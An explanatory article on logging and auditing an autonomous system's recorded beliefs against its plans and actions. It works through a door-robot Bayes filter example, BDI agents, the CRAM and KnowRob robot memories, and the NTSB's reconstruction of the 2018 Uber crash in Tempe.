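# Logging and auditing an AI agent's recorded beliefs against its planned actions

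## What it means to record a machine's beliefs, plans and actions

Autonomous systems such as delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents choose their actions based on an estimate of their environment, and many also hold a plan. A system can record both in a timestamped file as it runs. An engineer or accident investigator can later use the file to check what the system took to be true, what it planned to do next, and whether its actions matched the estimate or the plan.

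Most of the vocabulary comes from robotics. *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005) defines the *state* as every aspect of the robot and its environment that can affect the future, such as where the walls are, where people are walking, how fast the robot is moving and whether one of its sensors has broken. No robot can keep track of all that, so designers choose a few variables. The robot cannot observe these variables directly. Even with satellite positioning, for example, it has to infer its location from noisy measurements. The result is a *state estimate*, or *belief*, which gives a probability to each possible combination of values for the chosen variables.

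A *plan* is the sequence of actions the system currently intends. An *action* is whatever it then does, including doing nothing. A *log* is a time-ordered record of beliefs, plans, actions or inputs. An *audit* is a later check of the log against the facts, the system's rules, or other entries in the log.

An audit can attribute beliefs to a machine without assuming that it has a mind. In the operational sense, a machine believes that a door is open if it holds some internal quantity that changes with evidence about the door and steers what the machine does about it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) takes the thermostat as a very simple case. It plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and one can say so without settling whether it has mental states. Even a belief this simple can be false, as when a thermostat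 beside a hot lamp keeps the heating off in a cold room.

### Updating a belief

Suppose a robot stands in front of a door and has no idea whether it is open, so that its belief starts at 0.5. Its sensor returns "open" for 90% of open doors, but also for 20% of closed ones. Bayes' rule gives the belief that the robot should hold after a reading:

P(open | reading) = P(reading | open) × P(open) / P(reading)

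The left side is the probability that the door is open, given the reading. The numerator on the right is the probability that an open door would produce this reading, multiplied by the probability, before the reading, that the door was open. The denominator is the total probability of getting this reading, whether the door is open or closed. For one "open" reading, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The denominator adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a closed door, so the new belief is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If a second reading is also "open", the same calculation with 0.82 in place of 0.5 gives about 0.95, provided that the two readings err independently.

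Thrun and colleagues work this example with a poorer sensor, one that returns "open" for only 60% of open doors. A single "open" reading brings the belief to 0.75. Their robot then pushes the door. A push opens a closed door four times in five, so the belief rises to 0.95 before any new reading. They call the general procedure the *Bayes filter*. At each step it predicts what the latest action has done to the state, then corrects the prediction with the latest measurement. It needs only the previous belief, the action and the measurement, so an auditor who has those three and the error rates can redo any step without replaying the whole run.

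Another "open" reading raises the belief in the textbook's example to 0.983, and the book warns against acting on that as if it were certainty. The confidence needed before acting depends on how serious a mistake would be. A 0.983 chance of not crashing, for example, would be too low for an aircraft's autopilot.

### Four comparisons on one log

Give the robot with the better sensor a parcel to deliver to a desk behind the door. Going round by another corridor costs one unit of time. Hitting a closed door costs ten. Driving at the door then has an expected cost of ten times the probability that it is closed, so the robot should drive only when its belief that the door is open exceeds 0.9. Below that it should take another reading, which costs next to nothing. A normal run leaves this log:

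| Time | Latest input | Belief that door is open | Plan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | none | 0.50 | read sensor, then decide | read sensor |
| 10:00:01 | "open" | 0.82 | read sensor again, then decide | read sensor |
| 10:00:02 | "open" | 0.95 | drive through, stop at desk | drive forward |
| 10:00:06 | past the doorway, no contact | 1.00 (rounded) | stop at desk | drive forward |
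| 10:00:09 | desk reached | 1.00 (rounded) | stop | stop |

A ceiling camera separate from the robot shows that the door stood open throughout. An auditor can now compare the belief with the world, the belief with earlier beliefs and evidence, the plan with the belief, and the action with the plan. All four comparisons show no mismatch here. Changing one line of the log at a time can make each comparison fail on its own, though in some cases the run then goes differently and the later lines no longer appear.

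The auditor can first compare the log with the world. The camera now shows a closed door, and the line for 10:00:06 reads "contact", with the belief at zero and the robot backing away. Before the collision, the robot falsely believed the door was open, but that belief followed from its readings, the plan was right for a robot that was 95% sure, and the wheels carried out the plan. One collision cannot show whether 0.95 was the wrong number, because a closed door should yield two false readings in a row 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). To find out, the auditor would have to collect many occasions on which the robot logged 0.95 and check whether about 19 in 20 of the doors were open. If the door was made of glass, both readings may have failed for the same reason, in which case 0.95 was too high.

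To illustrate the comparison with the evidence, we can keep the door open and change only the input at 10:00:02, from "open" to "closed". The belief should have dropped to 0.36, but the log still records 0.95, perhaps because a software fault discarded the reading or counted it as "open". Since the door happens to be open, the robot still delivers the parcel, and a bystander would notice nothing wrong. A log that kept beliefs but not sensor inputs would also show no error. Only someone with the inputs and the sensor's error rates can recalculate the belief and find the fault, which could cause a collision on another day.

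If the line at 10:00:01 shows the robot driving straight through with a belief of 0.82 that the door is open, the plan is a mistake given that belief. Driving on has an expected cost of 1.8 units, against one unit for the detour, and a second reading would have cost almost nothing. The plan is a mistake even though the door is again open and the parcel arrives a second early. The auditor must know the costs as well as the belief to judge this, because if a collision cost only four units, driving on would have beaten the detour. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value that an action loses compared with the best action available under the system's own belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates this quantity for a language model.

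In the last case, only the final action changes. The plan at 10:00:09 is to stop, but the action is "drive forward". The robot's belief about its position was correct and so was its plan, yet it runs into the desk. The fault lies somewhere between the planner and the wheels, perhaps in a late message or a second controller that overrode the first. How much the auditor can see depends on what the action column records. If it records commands, the log will show "stop" even when the brakes fail and the robot keeps rolling. Wheel counters are sensors, but Thrun and colleagues classify their readings as control data because the readings measure the effect of a command.

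In two of these four faulty runs, the robot delivers the parcel without incident. It hits the door in only one run, and in that run its software may have worked exactly as its designers intended.

### Agents that store the items separately

The door log requires a system with a belief, a set of costs and a plan that an engineer can find and copy out. Software built on the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model has these by design. The model comes from philosophy. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct part in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave a formal version of his theory in which intention has equal status with belief and desire.

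Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use air traffic management to argue that an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A program that sequences landings receives wind reports only from some aircraft at some places, so it has to store a picture of the wind and update it after every report. This stored picture makes up its beliefs, and can be as simple as a variable or a database. The program also needs desires, which are its objectives and their payoffs, and these may conflict. If it recomputed the best landing sequence every time the wind changed, the wind might change again before it finished, but if it never reconsidered its first sequence, it might miss its objectives. It therefore stores its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsiders it only under set conditions. In OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport, the scheduling agent kept to a sequence until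 it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time.

This makes it harder to compare an agent's plan with its beliefs. If the wind shifts, another sequence of actions may become better, but the log will show the agent rightly keeping the old one. An auditor has to judge the plan by the agent's rule for dropping plans, so the auditor needs to know that rule.

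Rao and Georgeff point out that a BDI system need not store its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. They kept them separate in their own system partly because this helps when the system must communicate with people, and because they expected it to simplify verification. Rao (1996) observed that implemented BDI systems had generally also held the three attitudes as data structures. This makes logging much easier, because a program can copy a data structure to a file unchanged.

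*Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, describes a log of actions and beliefs for agents written in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming language. In its example, a robot patrols four waypoints, numbered 0 to 3. Each of the robot's plans has a guard, which is a condition on its beliefs. If the robot's goal is to be at waypoint 1 and it believes it is at waypoint 0, it executes move(0, 1). Checking a plan against the robot's beliefs therefore means checking the plan's guard. Each log entry records the action, how the robot's beliefs changed between the action's start and end, and whether the action succeeded or failed. The agent judges success by comparing the change in beliefs with the action's expected effect. In one sample log, the first move(0, 1) succeeds, but after each of the next four the robot believes it is at waypoint 3, as might happen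 if something blocked the path. After enough failures, the agent rewrites its description of the action and patches the plans that use it.

The agent uses the log for its own repairs, and an outside auditor would want more from it. "Success" means that the agent believes it succeeded, so a robot with a faulty position estimate could repeatedly record success at the wrong waypoint. The log also has a fixed length, so once it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest.

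### Networks whose numbers carry no labels

In a BDI agent, somebody decided what each variable stands for. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training. As the network processes an input, it computes further numbers, called *activations*. Nobody assigned these a meaning, so there is no line of code where a logger could be attached to record a belief. A network that steers a robot from camera images might compute something that works like the probability that a door is open. It might spread that information over thousands of numbers, or steer without representing the door at all.

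Researchers have two main ways to fill in the missing column. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as whether the door is open, from the network's activations. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a language model (a network trained to produce text) writes before it answers or acts. Either method can supply an entry for the log, but the entry may not reflect what caused the action.

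Chalmers calls the full goal *thought logging*, in which a system takes in the computational facts about an AI and produces a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. His short example lists a goal (to win a game of chess), a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain move will win, a second goal (to make that move) and then the move itself, much like the door log. Detecting a topic in the activations is far from enough, because it doesn't show which attitude the model has. If a lending model represents the statement that some group is often refused loans, it matters a great deal whether the model believes the statement or aims to make it true. Chalmers thought partial progress was possible, but wrote that the field did not yet have broad and reliable techniques.

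Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs to log, since the models only predict the next piece of text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewarded with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some matters. They acknowledge that this shows only that beliefs are possible, and set four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence does not change the belief. It should take the same form across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. And the model should use it in deciding what to output. The door robot's variable meets the last requirement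 by design, because the planner reads it. For a quantity decoded from activations, someone has to demonstrate that the model uses it, for instance by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a model's behaviour is consistent, without examining the inside of the network. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depended on a single hidden number, its degree of belief. They inferred this number from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. The predictions ranked the answers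 correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

That is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how the stronger models behave, at least where the unknown is a yes-or-no question. It helps less with a log, because the number comes from many separate answers about the same case. An auditor who wants to know why the robot drove forward at 10:00:02 needs the belief it was acting on at that second of that run.

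## A household robot that could be asked what it had believed

In 2010, researchers at the Technische Universität München built a log that people could use to find out what a household robot had believed. The robot ran on CRAM (Cognitive Robot Abstract Machine), a toolbox for writing robot control programs that Beetz, Mösenlechner and Tenorth introduced in *CRAM*. In *Becoming Action-aware through Reasoning about Logged Plan Execution Traces*, Mösenlechner, Demmel and Beetz extended the toolbox to record the robot's beliefs along with the execution of its plans. In their opening example, someone asks the robot why it opened a cupboard, and it answers that it believed Michael's cup was inside.

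### What the robot recorded

A CRAM plan is a control program with labels that other software can reason about. The programmer names each routine after the condition it should bring about, so Achieve(ObjectInHand(cup)) is the routine that gets the cup into the robot's hand. While the routine runs, the system infers that the robot intends to hold the cup. If the routine succeeds, the system infers that the robot believes it is holding the cup. Routines labeled Perceive check a condition without permanently changing the room. They may open a cupboard to see whether a cup is still there, as long as they close it again.

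Large plans call smaller ones. For example, the plan for putting an object on the table calls routines to find the object, pick it up and put it down. As the robot works, CRAM records each routine in a *task tree*, under the routine that called it. Each entry holds the routine's goal, the values of its variables at different stages and the times when its status changed. In one sample entry, the list of observed objects is empty when task T-4 begins and contains two descriptions by the end of task T-7. The tasks above an entry show its purpose, and those below it can explain a failure. If the robot left a cup on the table, the tree may contain a failed Perceive task, which means that the robot could not see the cup.

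The program refers to objects by descriptions, called *designators*, which can gain properties during a run. When the camera detects coffee in a mug, the program adds Contains(Liquid) to the mug's description, and the motion planner then keeps the mug upright.

CRAM stores changing quantities, such as the robot's estimated position, in variables called *fluents*. A routine can wait for a fluent to become true before it continues. The program can also compute one fluent from several others. For example, the fluent "cup-gripped?" becomes true when the hand is close enough to the cup's handle, at nearly the right angle, and both fingers register enough force.

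Whenever a fluent changes, CRAM writes a snapshot containing the new value, the time and the fluent's identifier. The status of each task is also a fluent, so the log records when every task started and ended. From the snapshots and the task tree, CRAM can reconstruct the complete state of the program at any moment. It keeps the log in memory and saves it to disk as a whole. This suits debugging better than accident investigation, because a crash that cut the power would erase any part not yet saved.

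### Asking questions of the log

To make the log searchable, Mösenlechner and colleagues defined a set of logical predicates over it. Four of them do most of the work:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Holds(c, t) | The robot believed condition c at time t |
| TaskGoal(task, g) | The goal of the task was g |
| Subtask(a, b) | Task a called task b directly (Subtask+ also covers indirect calls) |
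| DesignatorPropertyAt(obj, p, t) | The robot's description of the object included property p at time t |

To find out whether the robot grasped anything green, a user searches for a task with the goal Achieve(ObjectInHand(obj)), notes when the task ended, and checks whether the object's description included Color(Green) then. The answer can be yes even if nobody asked for a green object, because the camera adds colours to the description. The query needs a time because properties change, as when someone empties a full cup. As printed, the query would also count a failed attempt to grasp a green object, so an auditor should add a condition on the task's outcome.

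Mösenlechner and colleagues print no query for the cupboard, but they do print one that finds out whether the robot drove somewhere in order to grasp an object. The same pattern works for the cupboard if the programmer adds a condition for an open door, here Open(Cupboard). The symbol ∧ means "and":

```
TaskGoal(tsk, Achieve(Open(Cupboard))) ∧ TaskStart(tsk, t)
∧ Subtask+(super, tsk) ∧ TaskGoal(super, Achieve(ObjectInHand(cup)))
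∧ Holds(Loc(cup, Cupboard), t)
```

The first line finds the task that opened the cupboard and the time it started. The second follows the task tree up to a task whose goal was to get the cup into the robot's hand. The third checks that the robot believed the cup was in the cupboard when it started opening the door. If all three lines match, the robot opened the cupboard as part of fetching the cup, and it believed the cup was there.

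This doesn't quite show that the robot opened the cupboard *because* of that belief. A program that opened every cupboard in turn would produce the same matches when it reached the right one. The auditor also has to read the plan and check that it uses the cup's believed location to choose a door.

The second query finds a mistake that ordinary error messages miss. Suppose the robot has to put one cup on the table and another on the counter. It puts a cup on the table, looks for a second one, finds the cup it has just put down and moves that to the counter. Both routines have succeeded, so neither reports an error. Mösenlechner and colleagues detect the mistake with a rule that can be written as follows, where ⇔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not":

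```
UnachievedGoalError(goal) ⇔
TopLevel(main) ∧ TaskEnd(main, end)
∧ Subtask(main, part) ∧ TaskGoal(part, goal)
∧ ¬Holds(goal, end)
```

The rule reports an error if a direct subtask of the main task had a goal that is not true when the main task ends. Here the two goals are a cup on the table and a cup on the counter. At the end the robot believes that the only cup it has moved is on the counter, so the rule reports the table goal as unachieved. The rule ignores lower-level goals because many of them should no longer be true by then. For example, the robot had to hold the cup while moving it, but it should not still be holding it at the end.

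The rule compares the robot's goals with its beliefs and uses no outside observation. If the robot saw the cup again and mistook it for a different one, it might go on believing that the first cup was still on the table, and the rule would not flag the error.

### How far the CRAM log can be trusted

The evaluation in the 2010 paper consists mostly of example queries like these. Mösenlechner and colleagues report that logging did not noticeably slow the robot, and that complex queries about fast-changing data, such as the robot's position, took less than five seconds. Simple queries could run while the robot was working. They ran no controlled test, and did not count how often the answers were right or compare the system with an engineer using ordinary debugging tools.

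There is still good reason to trust the answers about beliefs, because the log copies the variables the program uses to decide what to do. If the program looks for the cup in the cupboard, that is because a stored location points there, and the log includes that location. The programmers also defined what each variable stands for, so the auditor does not have to guess.

But the programmers' definitions can be wrong. If someone labels a routine Achieve(ObjectInHand(cup)) and the code only pushes the cup aside, the log will record an intention the robot never pursued. Mösenlechner and colleagues reduced this risk by defining conditions such as ObjectInHand from low-level events as far as possible, instead of from the labels. But their printed definition of ObjectInHand requires only that a pick-up occurred during the interval so, read literally, it would count the robot as still holding a cup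 it had already put down.

Some of the beliefs also depend on a routine's report of success. For example, the log records a pick-up when the arm's control module returns success, and the plan treats this module as a black box. If the cup slips from the fingers just as the module returns success, the log will record a false belief that only another sensor could expose.

### Episodic memories with pictures

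Beetz's group later moved to the University of Bremen and expanded these logs into *narrative-enabled episodic memories*, or NEEMs. *KnowRob 2.0* (Beetz, Beßler and colleagues, 2018) describes their two linked layers. One is a detailed recording of the robot's positions, images and control signals. The other represents the same events in symbols, including the robot's tasks, its goals and the effects it observed. Users can query the memories for what the robot did and why, what it saw, and what it believed at the time.

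In one example, a robot clears a table with a bowl and a spoon on it. The entry for one moment records that the robot was looking for an object, which object it detected, and where in the camera image the object appeared. Unlike a list of beliefs, this entry lets an auditor who doubts that the object was a spoon look at the part of the image that led the robot to that belief.

KnowRob 2.0's query for the robot's own position, though, returns only the position that the robot's Bayes filter rates most probable. If the filter gave a probability of 0.40 to a spot by the fridge and 0.35 to one by the sink, the query would return the fridge spot, just as it would if that spot had 0.99. An auditor needs the other probabilities to judge whether the robot should have looked around before reaching for something. The 2010 system logged every change to its fluents, including one for the particle cloud,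 a set of sample positions that approximates the whole distribution.

KnowRob's documentation includes queries that help explain how a false belief arose. One example, in *Reasoning about logged robot experiences*, checks whether the robot's elbow was in view of its head camera at a given moment. It was, and an arm in view may have hidden an object.

Later work made it easier to check beliefs against the world. *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon, 2023) describes a robot that keeps a detailed virtual copy of its kitchen and updates it from its sensors. The robot's present belief state is the last instant of the memory it is currently recording. The software can draw this state as a picture and set it beside a camera image from the same instant. If the picture shows a cup where the camera image shows a bare table, the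 belief was false. The paper illustrates the method with one pair of images and gives no error rate. The robot also assumes it knows every object in the room until it detects a new one, so the picture will leave out anything it has failed to notice.

The same architecture can include neural networks, which Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon treat as black-box functions. The log can hold a network's output, such as the label "spoon", but it does not show how the network produced it.

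### Comparing the user's version with the agent's

To query a CRAM log, the user has to know which task or belief to ask about, but often the user knows only that the robot did something surprising. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, start from the surprising behaviour. They assume that the user has an idea of what the agent believed and which plans it had, and can work out from this what it should have done. The software compares this expected run with the agent's actual run, one question at a time, until it finds where the two differ.

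Their belief-desire-intention agents select the first plan on their list whose guard matches their beliefs. In their main example, a Mars rover drives to a waypoint and is then supposed to drive to another location to drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the user asks why it did not make the second move at time 17. The rover asks why the user expected it to. The user names the plan for the second move, which requires the rover to be at the waypoint, to have the goal of reaching the drilling site and to believe that the terrain is safe. The rover agrees that it met the first two conditions. The user thinks that it has believed the terrain to be safe since time 6, but the rover dropped this belief at time 15 because it perceived that the terrain was no longer safe. The user had missed that percept.

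The user and the robot can also disagree about the plans. In a second example, a robot at a nuclear waste store has a wall and some barrels to inspect. It inspects the barrels first, and the user asks why it did not inspect the wall. They agree on the facts, but the user thought the wall took priority, while the robot's list puts the barrels first.

Dennis and Oren give proof sketches for two useful properties. First, the dialogue always ends, because each explanation refers to an earlier moment and the run has a first moment. Second, if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a plan that one side does not know, a different order of priority, or a different percept. Each dialogue may find only one of these differences, so the user may have to correct that mistake and start again.

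The proofs assume that both sides apply the agent's rules without error, but people forget beliefs and misapply rules. Dennis and Oren did not test the method on people; the "human" in their examples is a second software agent. The method also traces the agent's actions back to its percepts without checking whether those percepts were accurate. If the rover's terrain sensor was faulty, the dialogue would correctly explain why the rover stopped, but it would not show whether the ground was safe.

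### Checking expectations during the run

An agent can run some checks itself while it works. In *goal-driven autonomy*, an agent derives expectations from its plan and compares them with what it observes. If it finds a discrepancy, it looks for an explanation and may change its goals. For example, a naval convoy delivering equipment might meet an unknown vessel and either turn back or wait while its escorts investigate.

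The agent has to decide what to check, because sensing takes time and power. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) compares several ways of deciding in two simulations. In one, Marsworld, an agent must make a signal by having enough beacons, fires or flares active at once, and any of these can go out after the agent has moved on. An agent with *immediate expectations* checks only the conditions its next action needs and the effects that action should have. If it confirms that beacon 5 is on and then moves away, it will still believe the beacon is on after the beacon has failed.

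An agent with *informed expectations* keeps a running list of the conditions its actions should have brought about. After every action, it updates the list:

new list = (old list − conditions the action makes false) + conditions the action makes true

Beacon 5 stays on the list, so the agent checks it again and discovers the failure. *Eager expectations* cover everything in the agent's stored picture of the world, including facts irrelevant to its goal.

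In their first experiment, Dannenhauer and colleagues ran 1,000 random scenarios in each simulation and did not let the agents check their goals before stopping. Agents with immediate expectations failed to achieve most of their goals, often because they falsely believed they had succeeded. Agents with informed or eager expectations achieved all of their goals, and the informed ones had lower sensing costs. In the second experiment, every agent checked its goal before stopping and continued if necessary, so all of them eventually succeeded. The table gives their average sensing cost as a percentage of the cost of sensing everything. In Blockscraft, the other simulation, the agent builds a tower while others add and remove blocks.

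| What the agent checks | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate expectations | 15.68 | 16.04 |
| Informed expectations, after every action | 9.63 | 20.38 |
| Informed expectations, every 5 actions | 3.22 | 4.64 |
| Informed expectations, every 20 actions | 7.34 | 8.11 |

Checking every five actions took the least work in both simulations. Agents that checked too rarely reached false conclusions about their goals and had to do more sensing later.

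These checks would give an auditor a log of repeated comparisons between the agent's beliefs and the world. A belief can be out of date between checks, so the log should also record when the agent last verified it. The simulated sensors always reported the condition they checked correctly, but a real sensor can raise a false alarm or confirm a false belief.

Informed expectations would also miss the kitchen robot's mistake with the cup. When the robot picks the cup up again, "cup on table" becomes false, so the update removes that condition from the list and the agent finds no discrepancy. To catch the mistake, the agent has to check its original goals, as Mösenlechner and colleagues' rule does.

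## Two crash records: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Driverless cars keep records similar to the kitchen robot's, and after two serious crashes investigators used them to work out what each car had believed about a pedestrian. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco, on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) with her trapped underneath.

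Both cars, like the kitchen robot, stored their beliefs as explicit state variables whose meanings the designers had fixed, so investigators could read the entries directly. An entry could record the belief that an object was a bicycle, that it would keep to the left lane, or that something had hit the side of the car.

### What the Uber car recorded

At 9:58 p.m. the Uber car, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system, was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The woman was crossing on foot from the median, on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk.

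The driving system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted the object's path, and changed the car's motion plan if that path crossed the car's. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described these steps in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table below condenses the report's table. "No change" means that the NTSB lists no change to the motion plan because of that object.

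| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Motion plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (by radar) | none | no change |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | static | no change |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static | no change |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | no change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between left lane and static | no change |
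| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static | no change |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left | no change |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's lane | steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | steering round it no longer possible; hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | slow down gradually, sound an alert |
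| 0.02 | 39.0 | not listed | not listed | operator takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her and tracked her until the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted only 1.2 seconds before impact that she would be in the car's path.

### Why the system could not predict her path

The software predicted where an object would go by combining a typical goal for that class of object with the object's *tracking history*, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. But when an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier history and made its next prediction as if it had just discovered the object.

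The entries at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds show the effect. When the label changed to "bicycle", the software had no usable history, although the sensors had been following her across the road for three seconds, and it predicted that the bicycle would stay still. A tenth of a second later it had a little history again. A person walks about 14 cm in that time, which is probably too little to show which way she was heading, so the prediction rested mostly on the goal. Bicycles in a lane usually travel along it, and the software placed this one in the lane next to the car's.

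A Bayes filter doesn't lose information in this way, because each update starts from the previous belief. The Uber software behaved like a door robot that resets its belief to 0.5 whenever it reclassifies the door's material.

The label "other" caused a further problem. It meant that the system had not identified the object, so it could not assign a typical goal. The software then adopted the definite belief that the object would stay where it was, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. A system that cannot predict where an object is going should instead allow for several directions.

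Labeling her a pedestrian would have helped only partly. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed it to consider jaywalking. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

### One second of waiting

When the system finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second by design. Uber called this *action suppression* and applied it in emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a *jerk* of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which braking builds up, so a low limit makes the ride smoother but slows the start of an emergency stop.

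During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator had a chance to take over during the second, but the system gave no alert when it began. If the hazard was still there at the end, the system would brake up to its limits if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

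These rules worked badly together. An emergency was by definition a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve. After another second at 45 mph, the car would be 20 m closer, so braking within the limits would still not work unless the obstacle had moved, the alarm was false, or there was now a path around it. The rules therefore led to the gentle slowdown when a real obstacle stayed in the lane.

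A calculation, which is plain arithmetic and not an NTSB finding, shows how early the system had to recognise the danger. At 45 mph a car travels 20.1 m each second. With a jerk of 5 m/s³, braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car covers the following distances:

- While braking builds up: 20.1 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.9 m, by which time the speed has fallen by 4.9 m/s to 15.2 m/s.
- At full permitted braking: 15.2²/(2 × 7) = 16.5 m.

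The total is about 42 m, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at 45 mph. Going by the speeds in the table, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds and about 28 m away at 1.5 seconds. At 2.5 seconds it could still have stopped within its limits, with a few metres left for any delay in the brakes. Its recorded belief at that moment was that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane. By the next change in the table, the car could no longer stop within those limits. Under the system's rules, then, the belief at 2.5 seconds mattered more than the emergency response at 1.2 seconds.

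That conclusion depends on the limits, which Uber had chosen. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Stopping at that rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have taken about 21 of the remaining 22 m, not counting any delay. Braking that hard might not have prevented the crash, but it would have made the impact far slower.

The car also didn't need to stop completely, because the woman was still walking and slowing down would have given her time to get clear. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk in a straight line,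 so the real result might have been worse. Still, a better emergency response could have saved her even after the false belief at 2.5 seconds.

### The four comparisons in Tempe

The system's beliefs are easy to compare with what happened here. Its serious error was predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane, when the pedestrian was walking across it. The label "bicycle" was a lesser problem, since she was pushing one.

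Comparing the beliefs with the evidence takes more care. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and its predictions followed the rules Uber had given it, so an auditor who recalculated each belief by those rules would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the rules, which left out good evidence that the system already had. Redoing the calculation was enough in the door example, but here the auditor also has to ask whether it was the right calculation.

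Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the car's plan fitted its belief, because it had no reason to brake for a bicycle that it expected to stay in its own lane. At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to steer to the right of what it classified as a stationary object. That would have made sense if the object had been stationary, but the woman was walking from left to right, towards the side where the car planned to pass. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer carry out that plan.

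The plan stopped matching the belief 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system believed that a bicycle was in its path and a collision was imminent but planned to do nothing for a second. Whether this was a mistake depends on how often such alarms were false and how much harm a needless emergency stop could do. Waiting can make sense if nearly every alarm is false. The plan at 0.2 seconds is much harder to defend, because the system had finished checking and was still going to slow only gently. The NTSB found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

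The last comparison, between the action and the plan, is inconclusive. The system planned a slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds later. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the car had begun to carry out the slowdown by then. The recorded speeds don't settle the question, because the car was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction, which it had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB gives this reason in a footnote, and a reader who missed it could easily take the drop from 44.8 to 40.5 mph as a reaction to the pedestrian.

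The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, and video from inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. The contributing factors the NTSB listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their growing complacency, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Investigators could learn from the log why the car did not brake, but not how much of the responsibility belonged to a system that Uber knew to be unfinished and how much to the people supervising it.

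### How far to trust the Tempe record

The investigators got the car's recorded beliefs from Uber, which had been operating the car. In the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report that came before the final one, investigators wrote that Uber had given them a "data summary" of relevant events. Uber also played back the sensor and vehicle data at their request, and the investigators used the output to build the timeline. The final report instead describes the material as a comprehensive dataset covering the whole trip. The members of the NTSB's vehicle automation group included one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and a Volvo director.

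The NTSB could check some of Uber's data independently. Volvo's control modules had recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and the NTSB confirmed that their figures for the car's motion, including its speed, matched Uber's. But the modules did not record how Uber's software classified the woman or predicted her path, so for those the investigators had only Uber's data.

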